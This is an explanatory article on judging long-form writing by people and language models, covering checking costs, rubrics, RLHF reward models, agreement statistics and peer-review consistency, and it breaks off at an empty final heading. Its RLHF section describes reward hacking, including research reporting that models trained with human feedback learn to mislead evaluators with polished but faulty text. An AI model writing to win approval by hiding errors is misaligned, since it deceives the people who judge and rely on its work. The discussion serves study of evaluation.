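# Judging long-form writing with people and language models: agreement, length bias and persuasion

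## Why long writing is hard to judge

Long-form writing is text of several paragraphs to many pages, such as an essay, a literature survey or a research report, with no single short answer to check it against. Judging such a text means scoring it or choosing between it and another text. Teachers and journal referees have long done this work. Language models now do a good deal of it too, often on texts that other language models wrote. Here, "judge" refers to both people and models. A model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in the technical literature, is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts.

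Developers use the verdicts to compare systems, for instance to see whether a new model writes better reports than the old one. They also train models on the verdicts, so models learn to write what the judges liked. A bad verdict produces a wrong ranking in a comparison, and in training it changes how the model writes.

If a model has to name the capital of Mongolia, a line of code can compare its answer with the right one. A 5,000-word report has no single right answer to compare it with, and it can be good in some respects and poor in others. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI systems that search for sources and write up what they find. It reports that evaluators mostly check short answers for an exact match, but judge reports on factual accuracy, citations, structure and coverage of the key points. The quality of the reasoning and prose also matters.

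### What it costs to check one report

Suppose a city council asks whether it should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones, and an AI research system returns 5,000 words with 60 cited claims and 40 sources. The council is invented, but the counts are ordinary: Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, ran a citation-checking tool on research manuscripts and found a median of about 60 cited claims and 39 references. The report reads well. It has a summary, clear headings and a confident recommendation. It also has four faults:

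- It puts the winter loss of range at 30%, where the source has 35%.
- It credits a real maintenance figure to the wrong city's trial.
- It leaves out the cost of a bigger grid connection at the depot.
- It infers reliability in winter from a trial that ran from May to September.

The wrong percentage and the misplaced maintenance figure are errors of correctness, and a judge can find them only by checking the sources. Coverage is even harder to assess, because only a judge who already knows what a report on electric buses should contain would notice that the grid connection is missing. A careful reader could catch the faulty inference if the report gives the dates of the trial. Organisation and prose are the only dimensions a judge can assess just by reading, and the report does well on both.

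Small errors of this kind occur in practice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong, all of them near misses. Two answers, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers that are real but in the wrong place in papers by AI research agents.

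Reading the bus report, without checking it for faults, would take only about 21 minutes at an average pace. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute.

To verify each cited claim, the judge has to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it contains the figure or causal claim that the report takes from it. Some sources will not open, and *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, has a separate label for claims that its checkers could not assess because of a dead link or a paywall. When Mocan and colleagues looked for the full text of 992 references, their tool found 57.6% of them, and 231 (23%) had no free copy anywhere on the web. At that rate, about nine of the bus report's 40 sources would be unavailable without a subscription, though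 the share varies a lot by field.

If every source did open, checking the 60 claims at five minutes each would take five hours. Five minutes is a guess, and probably too low. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts spent over 400 hours checking 944 claims from 20 AI-written research reports. That is about 25 minutes a claim over four rounds, or roughly 17 minutes for the first round alone, which took about two thirds of the experts' time. Huang and colleagues picked important and risky claims, so an average claim should take less time, but they also report that a single hard one can take hours. At 17 minutes each, the claims in the bus report would take 17 hours to check. Checking them would therefore take somewhere between 14 and 50 times as long as reading the report, not counting the claims that carry no citation.

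Very few judges have time to check a long piece of writing thoroughly. *CAPRA* (2026), which presents an AI feedback tool for student software projects, puts an instructor's thorough review of one project report at 30 to 45 minutes. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), expert graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on tasks that take a professional 404 minutes. Journalism has full-time fact-checkers, and Madhusoodanan, in *A 3,000-word story, 70 email questions ~ and a grateful writer*, describes a thread of 70 messages about the accuracy of one story. By contrast, Mocan and colleagues say that academic referees rarely verify whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it.

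A judge with 45 minutes for the bus report spends 21 reading it and has 24 left, enough to check about five claims at five minutes each. If the judge picks those claims at random, the chance of checking at least one of the two wrong ones is about one in six.

More time and expertise help less than one would hope. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports on their own research questions, and hid claims with known answers among the ones to check. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since about four in five of those claims were deliberately unsupported, most of the mistakes were probably unsupported claims that the specialists accepted. In an earlier pilot, attention faded over long sessions. Expertise was also narrow, as someone who worked on reinforcement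 learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about document retrieval.

A judge who has left 55 of 60 claims unchecked goes mostly by visible features such as headings, fluent sentences, a long list of references and a confident tone. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their graders often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Careful layout is some evidence of accuracy in human writing, because people who take care over layout often take care over facts. The evidence is weaker when the writer is a language model, which can produce tidy prose whether or not its facts are right.

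Appearance can also change how much checking a judge does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the worker weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. If an error takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to repair, and missing it loses c minutes later, then checking is worthwhile only while the probability of an error is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%, so nearly any draft deserves a check. But a hired judge doesn't have to act on the draft, and may lose much less time to a missed error. If that loss is only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 100%, and checking is never worthwhile.

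Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of what it really was, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, out of nine, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, and the false reassurance came from the experimenter rather than the writing, but people plausibly also check a report less closely when its polish makes it look careful.

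### Ways of asking for a verdict

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one text on its own, for example 6 out of 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two texts and chooses the better one. In listwise judging, the judge ranks a whole set of texts.

The choice matters because, as *Dear Algo* (2026) points out, these formats are used to answer different questions. A council that wants to know whether its report is good enough to act on needs a pointwise verdict, because a report can be better than another and still be bad. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students as uses that need absolute scores. But judges may use the scale differently, so one may give a 6 to a report that another gives an 8. Pairwise judging avoids this problem, which is one reason it is central to collecting preferences for training, but the number of comparisons grows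 quickly, with ten pairs for just five reports. A listwise judge reads each of the five only once but has to keep 25,000 words in mind while ranking them.

Judges usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict; with an analytic rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. A judge who had found all the faults in the bus report might give it 4 for correctness, 5 for coverage, 4 for reasoning and 9 each for organisation and prose. The overall score is 6.2 with equal weights, but 5.2 if correctness counts for 40%, coverage and reasoning for 20% each, and the other two for 10% each. Readers can see these weights and dispute them, which they can't do with a holistic score, even when the instructions mention several criteria. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic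 AI* (2026) has a model judge rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a single number from 1 to 10, so a reader who sees a 7 can't tell which of the three lowered the score.

An analytic rubric does not make judges check the sources. A judge who hasn't checked them still has to score "correctness", and will probably base that score on their general impression of the text, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect.

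Any of these arrangements can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent verdicts are across judges, or across occasions for one judge. Validity is how well the verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure. A judge who gives the bus report 4 on Monday and 8 on Friday is unreliable, and neither score is much use. Two judges who both score reports by counting references will agree perfectly, but their scores will have little validity, because the number of references has little to do with whether the council should buy the buses.

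Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their pilot. When they added a second checker from a slightly different specialty, the second checker often deferred to the first or settled on the same surface judgment. Agreement rose without any gain in correctness. Agreement coefficients are useful, but they measure only reliability.

Validity also depends on how one defines quality. In *DEER*, two human checkers agreed well on whether a cited page supported a claim, a narrow question with a visible answer. But Huang and colleagues point out that a claim can match its source and still be wrong if the source is outdated or cherry-picked.

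### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Training a model takes far more judgments than people can supply one at a time. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

First the developer collects preferences from people who see two responses to the same request and pick one. One widely used source is Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request and choose the better of two models' answers.

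Next the developer fits a reward model, a model that reads a request and a response and returns a single number, r. The standard method assumes that the chance of a judge preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two texts with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A text that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The data don't include the judges' reasons, so if judges tended to pick the longer text, whatever their reason, the fitted model can give higher scores to longer texts.

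The developer then trains the writing model. It writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats many thousands of times, usually with a penalty that keeps the writing model from becoming too different from its starting version.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge gives the feedback instead of people. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback as one use of pairwise model judges. Model feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, but any bias in the judge enters training without anyone having read the texts.

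Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developer wants. The closest measure is usually the verdict of several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to use at scale. The 60.8% that Huang and colleagues found is a reason not to treat even one expert's verdict as final. Human approval is what developers collect in practice, typically from individuals with limited time, who overlook subtle errors and tend to accept answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy. The reward model's score is a cheap automatic substitute for human approval, and it inherits these weaknesses.

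Suppose the council has a second bus report that is drier and less well laid out, but has the right figures and includes the grid connection. It is the better report, but the judge with 45 minutes may well prefer the polished one. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices might score the polished report 2 and the dry one 1, which amounts to predicting that 73% of judges will pick the polished one. That prediction could be exactly right, but a council that used the scores to choose a report would pick the worse one. A writer trained on those scores will produce more reports like the polished one.

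Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues distinguish two kinds, the second much more worrying. In the first, the writer exploits a quirk of the reward model that people do not share. The resulting text may be obviously bad, and a human reader can reject it. In the second, the writer exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from people, so the human reader approves the text too and the problem may go unnoticed.

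Anyone who relies on a verdict about long writing therefore needs to know three things. The first is whether the judges agree. If two qualified readers give the bus report 4 and 8, the score depends more on who read it than on the report. The second is whether the judges respond to features that should not matter. One can test this by adding 1,000 empty words to the report, or turning its paragraphs into bullet points, and checking whether the score changes. The third is whether the verdict is still reliable when the writer has been trained to get a high score. A judge can be accurate on ordinary reports and still fail on those of a model that has had thousands of attempts to learn what the judge likes. Wen and colleagues reported that human evaluators failed in this way after a model was trained with RLHF, but other researchers dispute the result.

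## Measuring how far judges agree

Suppose two readers each mark the same 100 reports as pass or fail. Each reader passes 80, and 65 of those are reports they both pass. The first reader alone passes 15, the second alone passes another 15, and both fail the remaining 5. Percentage agreement is the share of texts on which the verdicts match, which here is (65 + 5)/100 = 70%.

Seventy per cent sounds respectable, but two people who never opened the reports could nearly match it. If each passed 80 at random, they would both pass a given report with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on about 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

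κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For the two readers, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a more extreme case. If one observer answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects and another answers "no" for all 100, they agree on 80% of the subjects, but their kappa is zero. Bland also gives a formula for kappa's standard error, √(p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²)), which comes to 0.14 for the two readers. The 95% interval for their kappa runs from about −0.22 to 0.34, so 100 reports are too few to show whether they agree more often than they would by chance.

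Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad texts. Suppose two readers each judge 90% of reports correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of reports whatever the mix. By Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the reports deserve to pass, but only 0.25 if 95% do. We may learn little about the readers from a low kappa on a set of mostly good reports, so it helps to see the percentage agreement and the pass rates beside it.

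Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is simpler to calculate in pairwise judging. If the two texts appear in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Judges who pick the same text 75% of the time have a kappa of about 0.5.

### Scores and rankings

Plain kappa counts a 6 against a 7 as a complete disagreement, no better than a 1 against a 9. That makes little sense for marks. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

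QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O_ij is the number of texts that got mark i from the first judge and mark j from the second. E_ij is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of marks on the scale. A three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. QWK is popular in automated essay scoring partly because it takes the order of the marks into account, according to *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025).

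Suppose one reader marks five reports 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a harsher reader marks the same reports 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their marks differ by 2 on every report, so the average squared gap is 4. Pairing every mark from the first reader with every mark from the second, regardless of report, gives an average squared gap of 8. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, or 1 − 4/8 = 0.50.

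The quadratic penalty is a convention, and *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that it need not match what the rubric means. A one-point gap that straddles the pass mark may matter more than a three-point gap well above it. QWK can also mislead when marks bunch together. If two readers each toss a coin to give every report a 6 or a 7, their marks will never differ by more than a point, but their QWK will be about zero. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had similarly bunched marks and added the adjacent agreement rate, the share of texts on which two marks differ by at most one point.

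Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of judges, and it still works if some judges skipped some texts:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between marks that different judges gave the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between marks drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to count a disagreement, for example as 0 or 1 for categories or as the squared gap for scores. On the five reports, D_o is 4 and D_e is 6.67, so alpha is 0.40. This is lower than QWK mainly because alpha pools the two readers' marks to calculate the disagreement expected by chance, so it doesn't allow for one reader being harsher.

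The usual way to measure agreement between two rankings is a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient for n texts without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of texts that both judges put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If two judges' rankings of five reports differ only in the order of the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 0.90 and tau is 0.80.

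### One reader or a panel

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for numerical scores, and it can describe the average of a panel as well as a single judge. It splits the variance of the scores into three parts: σ²_text for differences between texts, σ²_judge for differences in severity between judges, and σ²_rest for everything else, such as one reader's dislike of one particular report. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give these formulas for one judge and for the mean of k judges:

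ICC(1) = σ²_text / (σ²_text + σ²_judge + σ²_rest)

ICC(k) = σ²_text / (σ²_text + (σ²_judge + σ²_rest)/k)

If the three variances are 2, 1 and 2, one reader has a reliability of 2/5 = 0.40. Averaging divides only the unwanted variance, here 3, by the number of readers. The mean of three readers therefore has a reliability of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, and the mean of six has a reliability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.80.

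The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answers from the single-reader reliability R alone:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Gains in reliability shrink quickly as readers are added. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.80 takes six readers, and reaching 0.90 takes fourteen. If each of the six spent 17 hours checking the bus report's claims, the verdict would take 102 hours of work. In *Better Together*, where raters scored intelligence reports with a rubric, the reliability of the mean rose from 0.498 with two raters to 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen.

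The formula assumes that the readers' errors are independent. If two readers discuss a report before scoring it, or both trust the same misleading chart, the second reader repeats part of the first one's error and the average cancels less of it. When errors have an average correlation of c, n judges are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.2, six readers are worth three. The number can never exceed 1/c however many judges one adds.

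Model judges' errors are correlated, so a panel of them provides much less evidence than the same number of independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran five openly available models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6.

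Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges preferred one side. On one category of question, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation did so in 52%.

### Choosing a coefficient

| Kind of judgment | Suitable coefficient |
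|---|---|
| Pass or fail, categories or pairwise choices; two judges | Cohen's kappa, with percentage agreement |
| Marks on an ordered scale; two judges | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Several judges, or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores, from one judge or averaged over a panel | Intraclass correlation |
| Rankings | Spearman's coefficient or Kendall's tau |

The ICC formulas above measure absolute agreement. Leaving out σ²_judge makes them measure consistency instead, so a judge who is uniformly harsh doesn't lower the ICC. Ten Hove and colleagues explain that absolute agreement suits scores compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, while consistency suits rankings.

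The consistency version of the ICC is only safe for rankings if the same judges read every text. When texts are divided among a pool of judges, one text may get two harsh judges and another two lenient ones, so severity affects the ranking as well as the scores. If no two texts share a judge, the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC are identical.

### Common misreadings

Two judges' scores can correlate highly even when one judge is consistently more severe than the other. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, write a constant difference as y = x + c, where x is the first judge's score and y is the second's. For the five reports, c is −2 because the second reader always gives two points less.

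| Measure for the same ten marks | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.40 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| ICC, one reader, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| ICC, one reader, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1.00 |

If the pass mark is 6, the first reader passes three reports and the second passes one. A correlation of 1.00 does not show this difference. A simple remedy is to report the average signed difference, here −2, alongside the coefficient, as *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) does for automated marks. The table also supports a warning from ten Hove and colleagues that researchers who want a favourable result can search for a coefficient that gives one.

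The ICC for a panel's mean rating can also make individual raters look more reliable than they are. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the mean of three. Both figures are correct, but anyone who plans to rely on a single rater needs the lower one.

A coefficient also depends on which texts are judged. If the readers in the earlier example, with variances of 2, 1 and 2, were given reports from one strong system, the reports would differ much less from each other. If σ²_text fell from 2 to 0.5, the reliability of one reader would drop from 0.40 to 0.14, even though the readers judged exactly as before. Judges may therefore agree well on a test set that mixes excellent and dreadful reports but still be little use for choosing between two good systems.

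Verbal labels such as "good agreement" are conventions. Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the best-known set in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, as "clearly arbitrary" benchmarks for discussing one medical example. Bland prints a version by Altman beside it. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of ratings of hospital pharmacists' work, takes its ICC labels from Cicchetti and uses stricter ones for Krippendorff's alpha. The last column gives each scheme's label for 0.62.

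| Scheme | Coefficient | Bands | 0.62 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, then almost perfect | Substantial |
| Altman | Kappa | Poor to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, good to 0.80, then very good | Good |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, then excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, then excellent | Moderate |
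| CLEO study | Krippendorff's alpha | Poor below 0.67, moderate to 0.79, then high | Poor |

*Better Together* calls its two-rater reliability of 0.498 "fair", but Koo and Li would call it poor. They also advise applying the label to the whole 95% confidence interval instead of the single estimate. How much reliability is enough depends on the use. A level that is fine for comparing two systems over 500 reports may be far too low for deciding whether to fail one student.

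The last misreading is to conclude that a model judge outperforms experts when it agrees with their average more than they agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained annotators rated 60 AI replies to distressed people. The annotators' weighted kappa with each other was 0.40 on how far a reply endorsed the person's own view of events. Two model judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the annotators' ratings. Chi and colleagues warn against this conclusion because averaging removes some of the individual noise from the ratings the models are compared with.

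The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough size for this effect if kappa is treated as a correlation. If a model is exactly as good as one expert, and its errors are independent of theirs, its expected correlation with the mean of k experts is √(R × R_k), where R is the agreement between two individual experts and R_k is the reliability of the mean of k experts. With R = 0.40, the expected correlation is 0.48 for two experts and 0.59 for ten. Averaging two experts' ratings would therefore raise the models' agreement only to 0.48, below the observed 0.63. But the estimate of the experts' agreement is imprecise because it comes from only 60 replies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true figure were 0.57, a model no better than one expert would be expected to reach 0.64, about what both models scored.

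A fairer test compares the model with each expert separately. With three or more experts, another option is to leave out each expert in turn and compare both that expert and the model with the average of the others.

### When judges share a bias

The ICC lets us quantify the gap between reliability and validity, because σ²_text includes variance from any feature of the texts that judges respond to in the same way. Suppose that half of the variance of 2 in the example comes from quality and half from a shared taste for long reports, and that length is unrelated to quality. The six readers still have a reliability of 0.80. But their average score has a variance of 2.5, and only 1 of that comes from quality, so the correlation between the average score and quality is √(1/2.5) = 0.63.

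Now suppose training removes all six readers' taste for length. Their reliability falls to 1/1.5 = 0.67, because they no longer share a preference that made them agree, while the correlation with quality rises to √(1/1.5) = 0.82. Anyone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the training had made the panel worse. Hiring more readers instead wouldn't have solved the problem, because even an unlimited panel with the shared taste would have perfect reliability but a correlation with quality of only 0.71.

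A unanimous vote can still be wrong when judges share the same errors. Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. On the remaining 29 unanimous items, all nine gave the same wrong answer. Judging a pair of sentences is much simpler than judging a report, and a majority of people can be mistaken too.

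Accurate judges can still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time because each model made few errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

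Measuring validity takes some texts for which the right verdict is known, such as the hidden test claims that Huang and colleagues used.

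## Setting up human readers, and how far they agree

Having people judge the bus report means choosing the readers, deciding whether to train them, and giving them a rubric. It also means deciding how many people read each text, how much time they get, and what to do when they disagree. All of these choices affect agreement, and some raise it without making the verdicts more correct.

### Who reads, and what training they get

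The classic study of readers with no common training is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. In it, 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a scale of nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make the readers' grading consistent, because they wanted to know why educated people disagree about writing.

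No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. With 53 readers a wide spread is hard to avoid, since one reader who disagrees with the rest can add a grade. The median correlation between two readers was only 0.31, and this is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the number of readers. At that level, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three readers' grades a reliability of 0.57, and it takes nine readers to reach 0.80.

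Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a core of agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought". One group cared most about ideas, and the others about organisation, wording, mechanics such as spelling, or the personal style that Diederich called "flavor". Such groups call for some caution, because an earlier ETS study found less evidence of them. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed 20 readers' marks on 38 essays. They also found considerable agreement, but only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance. The evidence for Diederich's five groups is stronger, because correlations over 300 papers are almost three times as precise as correlations over 38.

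Sharing a profession didn't make readers agree much more. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of six lawyers would not have produced consistent grades. Expertise still matters for the bus report because a transport engineer is more likely to notice the missing grid connection.

Organisers of large examinations try to reduce disagreement by training readers. Typically, senior readers choose sample essays to illustrate each mark. New readers mark practice essays, compare their marks with the agreed ones and discuss the differences. During the real marking, supervisors mix in essays with known marks to catch readers who have become too harsh or too lenient.

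Consistent marking seems achievable. Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, notes that researchers had shown for years that English teachers can agree consistently when they quickly sort papers of differing quality by general impression. But nobody knew which qualities decided the result.

Training raises agreement partly by teaching readers what to value. That is fair to exam candidates, whose marks shouldn't depend on whether their reader cares more about ideas or spelling. It is riskier when a developer wants to know which of two systems writes better reports. If every reader is trained to weight layout heavily, they will agree more often, but they will also choose the polished bus report more often.

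### The rubric

A rubric can also lower agreement if its criteria are vague or its levels badly spaced, as Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) note in *iRULER*, drawing on research in education. They also cite evidence that people revise their criteria as they see more texts. It therefore makes sense to try a rubric on a few texts and fix its wording before the actual marking starts.

Even with a detailed rubric, raters can agree well on one criterion and hardly at all on another. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined the marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

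| Part of the rubric (maximum) | ICC, one reader | Mean, student essays | Mean, model essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (10) | 0.621 | 5.44 | 9.08 |
| Creative content (10) | 0.185 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Creative expression (10) | 0.158 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 0.091 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Total (100) | 0.605 | 53.44 | 71.79 |

Some of this contrast comes from the essays and the scale. On organisation, the model essays scored near the top and the student essays far below, and a wide spread raises the ICC. The printed scale for creative content offered only 0 or 10, so a slight difference of opinion could put two readers' scores ten points apart. But readers also seem to have disagreed about what natural Korean is. For phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students on average, while another rated the students above every model. The students' overall lead on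 phrasing comes from averaging these opposite opinions.

The models' lead in the total depends heavily on how the rubric allocates points. Spelling and a suitably formal register accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point lead. The model essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 markings. Half the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework the readers drew on. Without the spelling and register criteria, the models would still have led by about 10 points out of 85.

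This study is weak evidence about whether models write better than students. It had only two student essays for each of three school levels. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while marking it. The study is more useful for showing that readers can have a respectable ICC on total scores while barely agreeing on some of the criteria that make up the total.

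### How many readers, and for how long

The right number of readers per text depends on the purpose. A decision about one report needs several readers, because their average is more reliable. For comparing two systems, it is usually better to add texts than to add readers per text. In the earlier example, the variance was 2 between texts and 3 from everything else. Suppose there is money for 600 readings of each system's work. Three readers for each of 200 reports give the system's average score a standard error of √((2 + 3/3)/200) = 0.12. One reader for each of 600 reports gives √((2 + 3)/600) = 0.09, provided the reports are randomly assigned to different readers. A few reports still need two readers to measure agreement.

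The largest tests of whole panels come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two committees, which reviewed them independently. Each committee assigned every paper at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and the committees didn't know that any paper had a second set of reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this second experiment.

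| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Decisions differed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The 2021 figure slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Leaving those out raises the share of differing decisions to 26.6%.

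Committees reject most submissions, so two committees can agree often just by rejecting the same papers. Among the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. With random decisions at the same acceptance rate, it would have rejected 77%. The committees agreed less about which papers were best. One chose 29 for a talk or a special mention and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

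The reviewers on these panels were specialists with written guidelines, yet each one's score may have been no more reliable than a grade from one of Diederich's readers. In 2021 the two committees' average first scores had a correlation of 0.575. Assuming three reviewers per committee for each paper, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers. The exact match with Diederich's figure is a coincidence, and conference papers are very different from freshman essays, but both figures are low.

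Cortes and Lawrence give a more favourable estimate for 2014. They split the variance of the scores into the same three parts as the ICC: 1.28 for the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, 0.24 for differences in severity, and 1.27 for a remainder that they call subjective opinion. After a correction for severity, about half of the variance in a single reviewer's score is common to all reviewers. If this model fully described the scores, the averages of two groups of three reviewers would have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, but the correlation between the real committees' averages was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence also simulated the decisions and expected two committees to share a little over 60% of accepted papers, whereas the real committees shared about 50%. With so few accepted papers the gap could be chance, though they concede that the simulation may be optimistic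 because it simplifies how committees decide.

There is less evidence on how much time readers need. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions* (Gardiner, 2004) describes the long-standing criticism that readers doing holistic marking rush through essays and settle on their first impression. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, with higher scores and lower confidence. Haste is one explanation, but people who miss deadlines may also differ from those who don't. The experiment was too small to show whether late reviews affected agreement.

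### What to do when readers disagree

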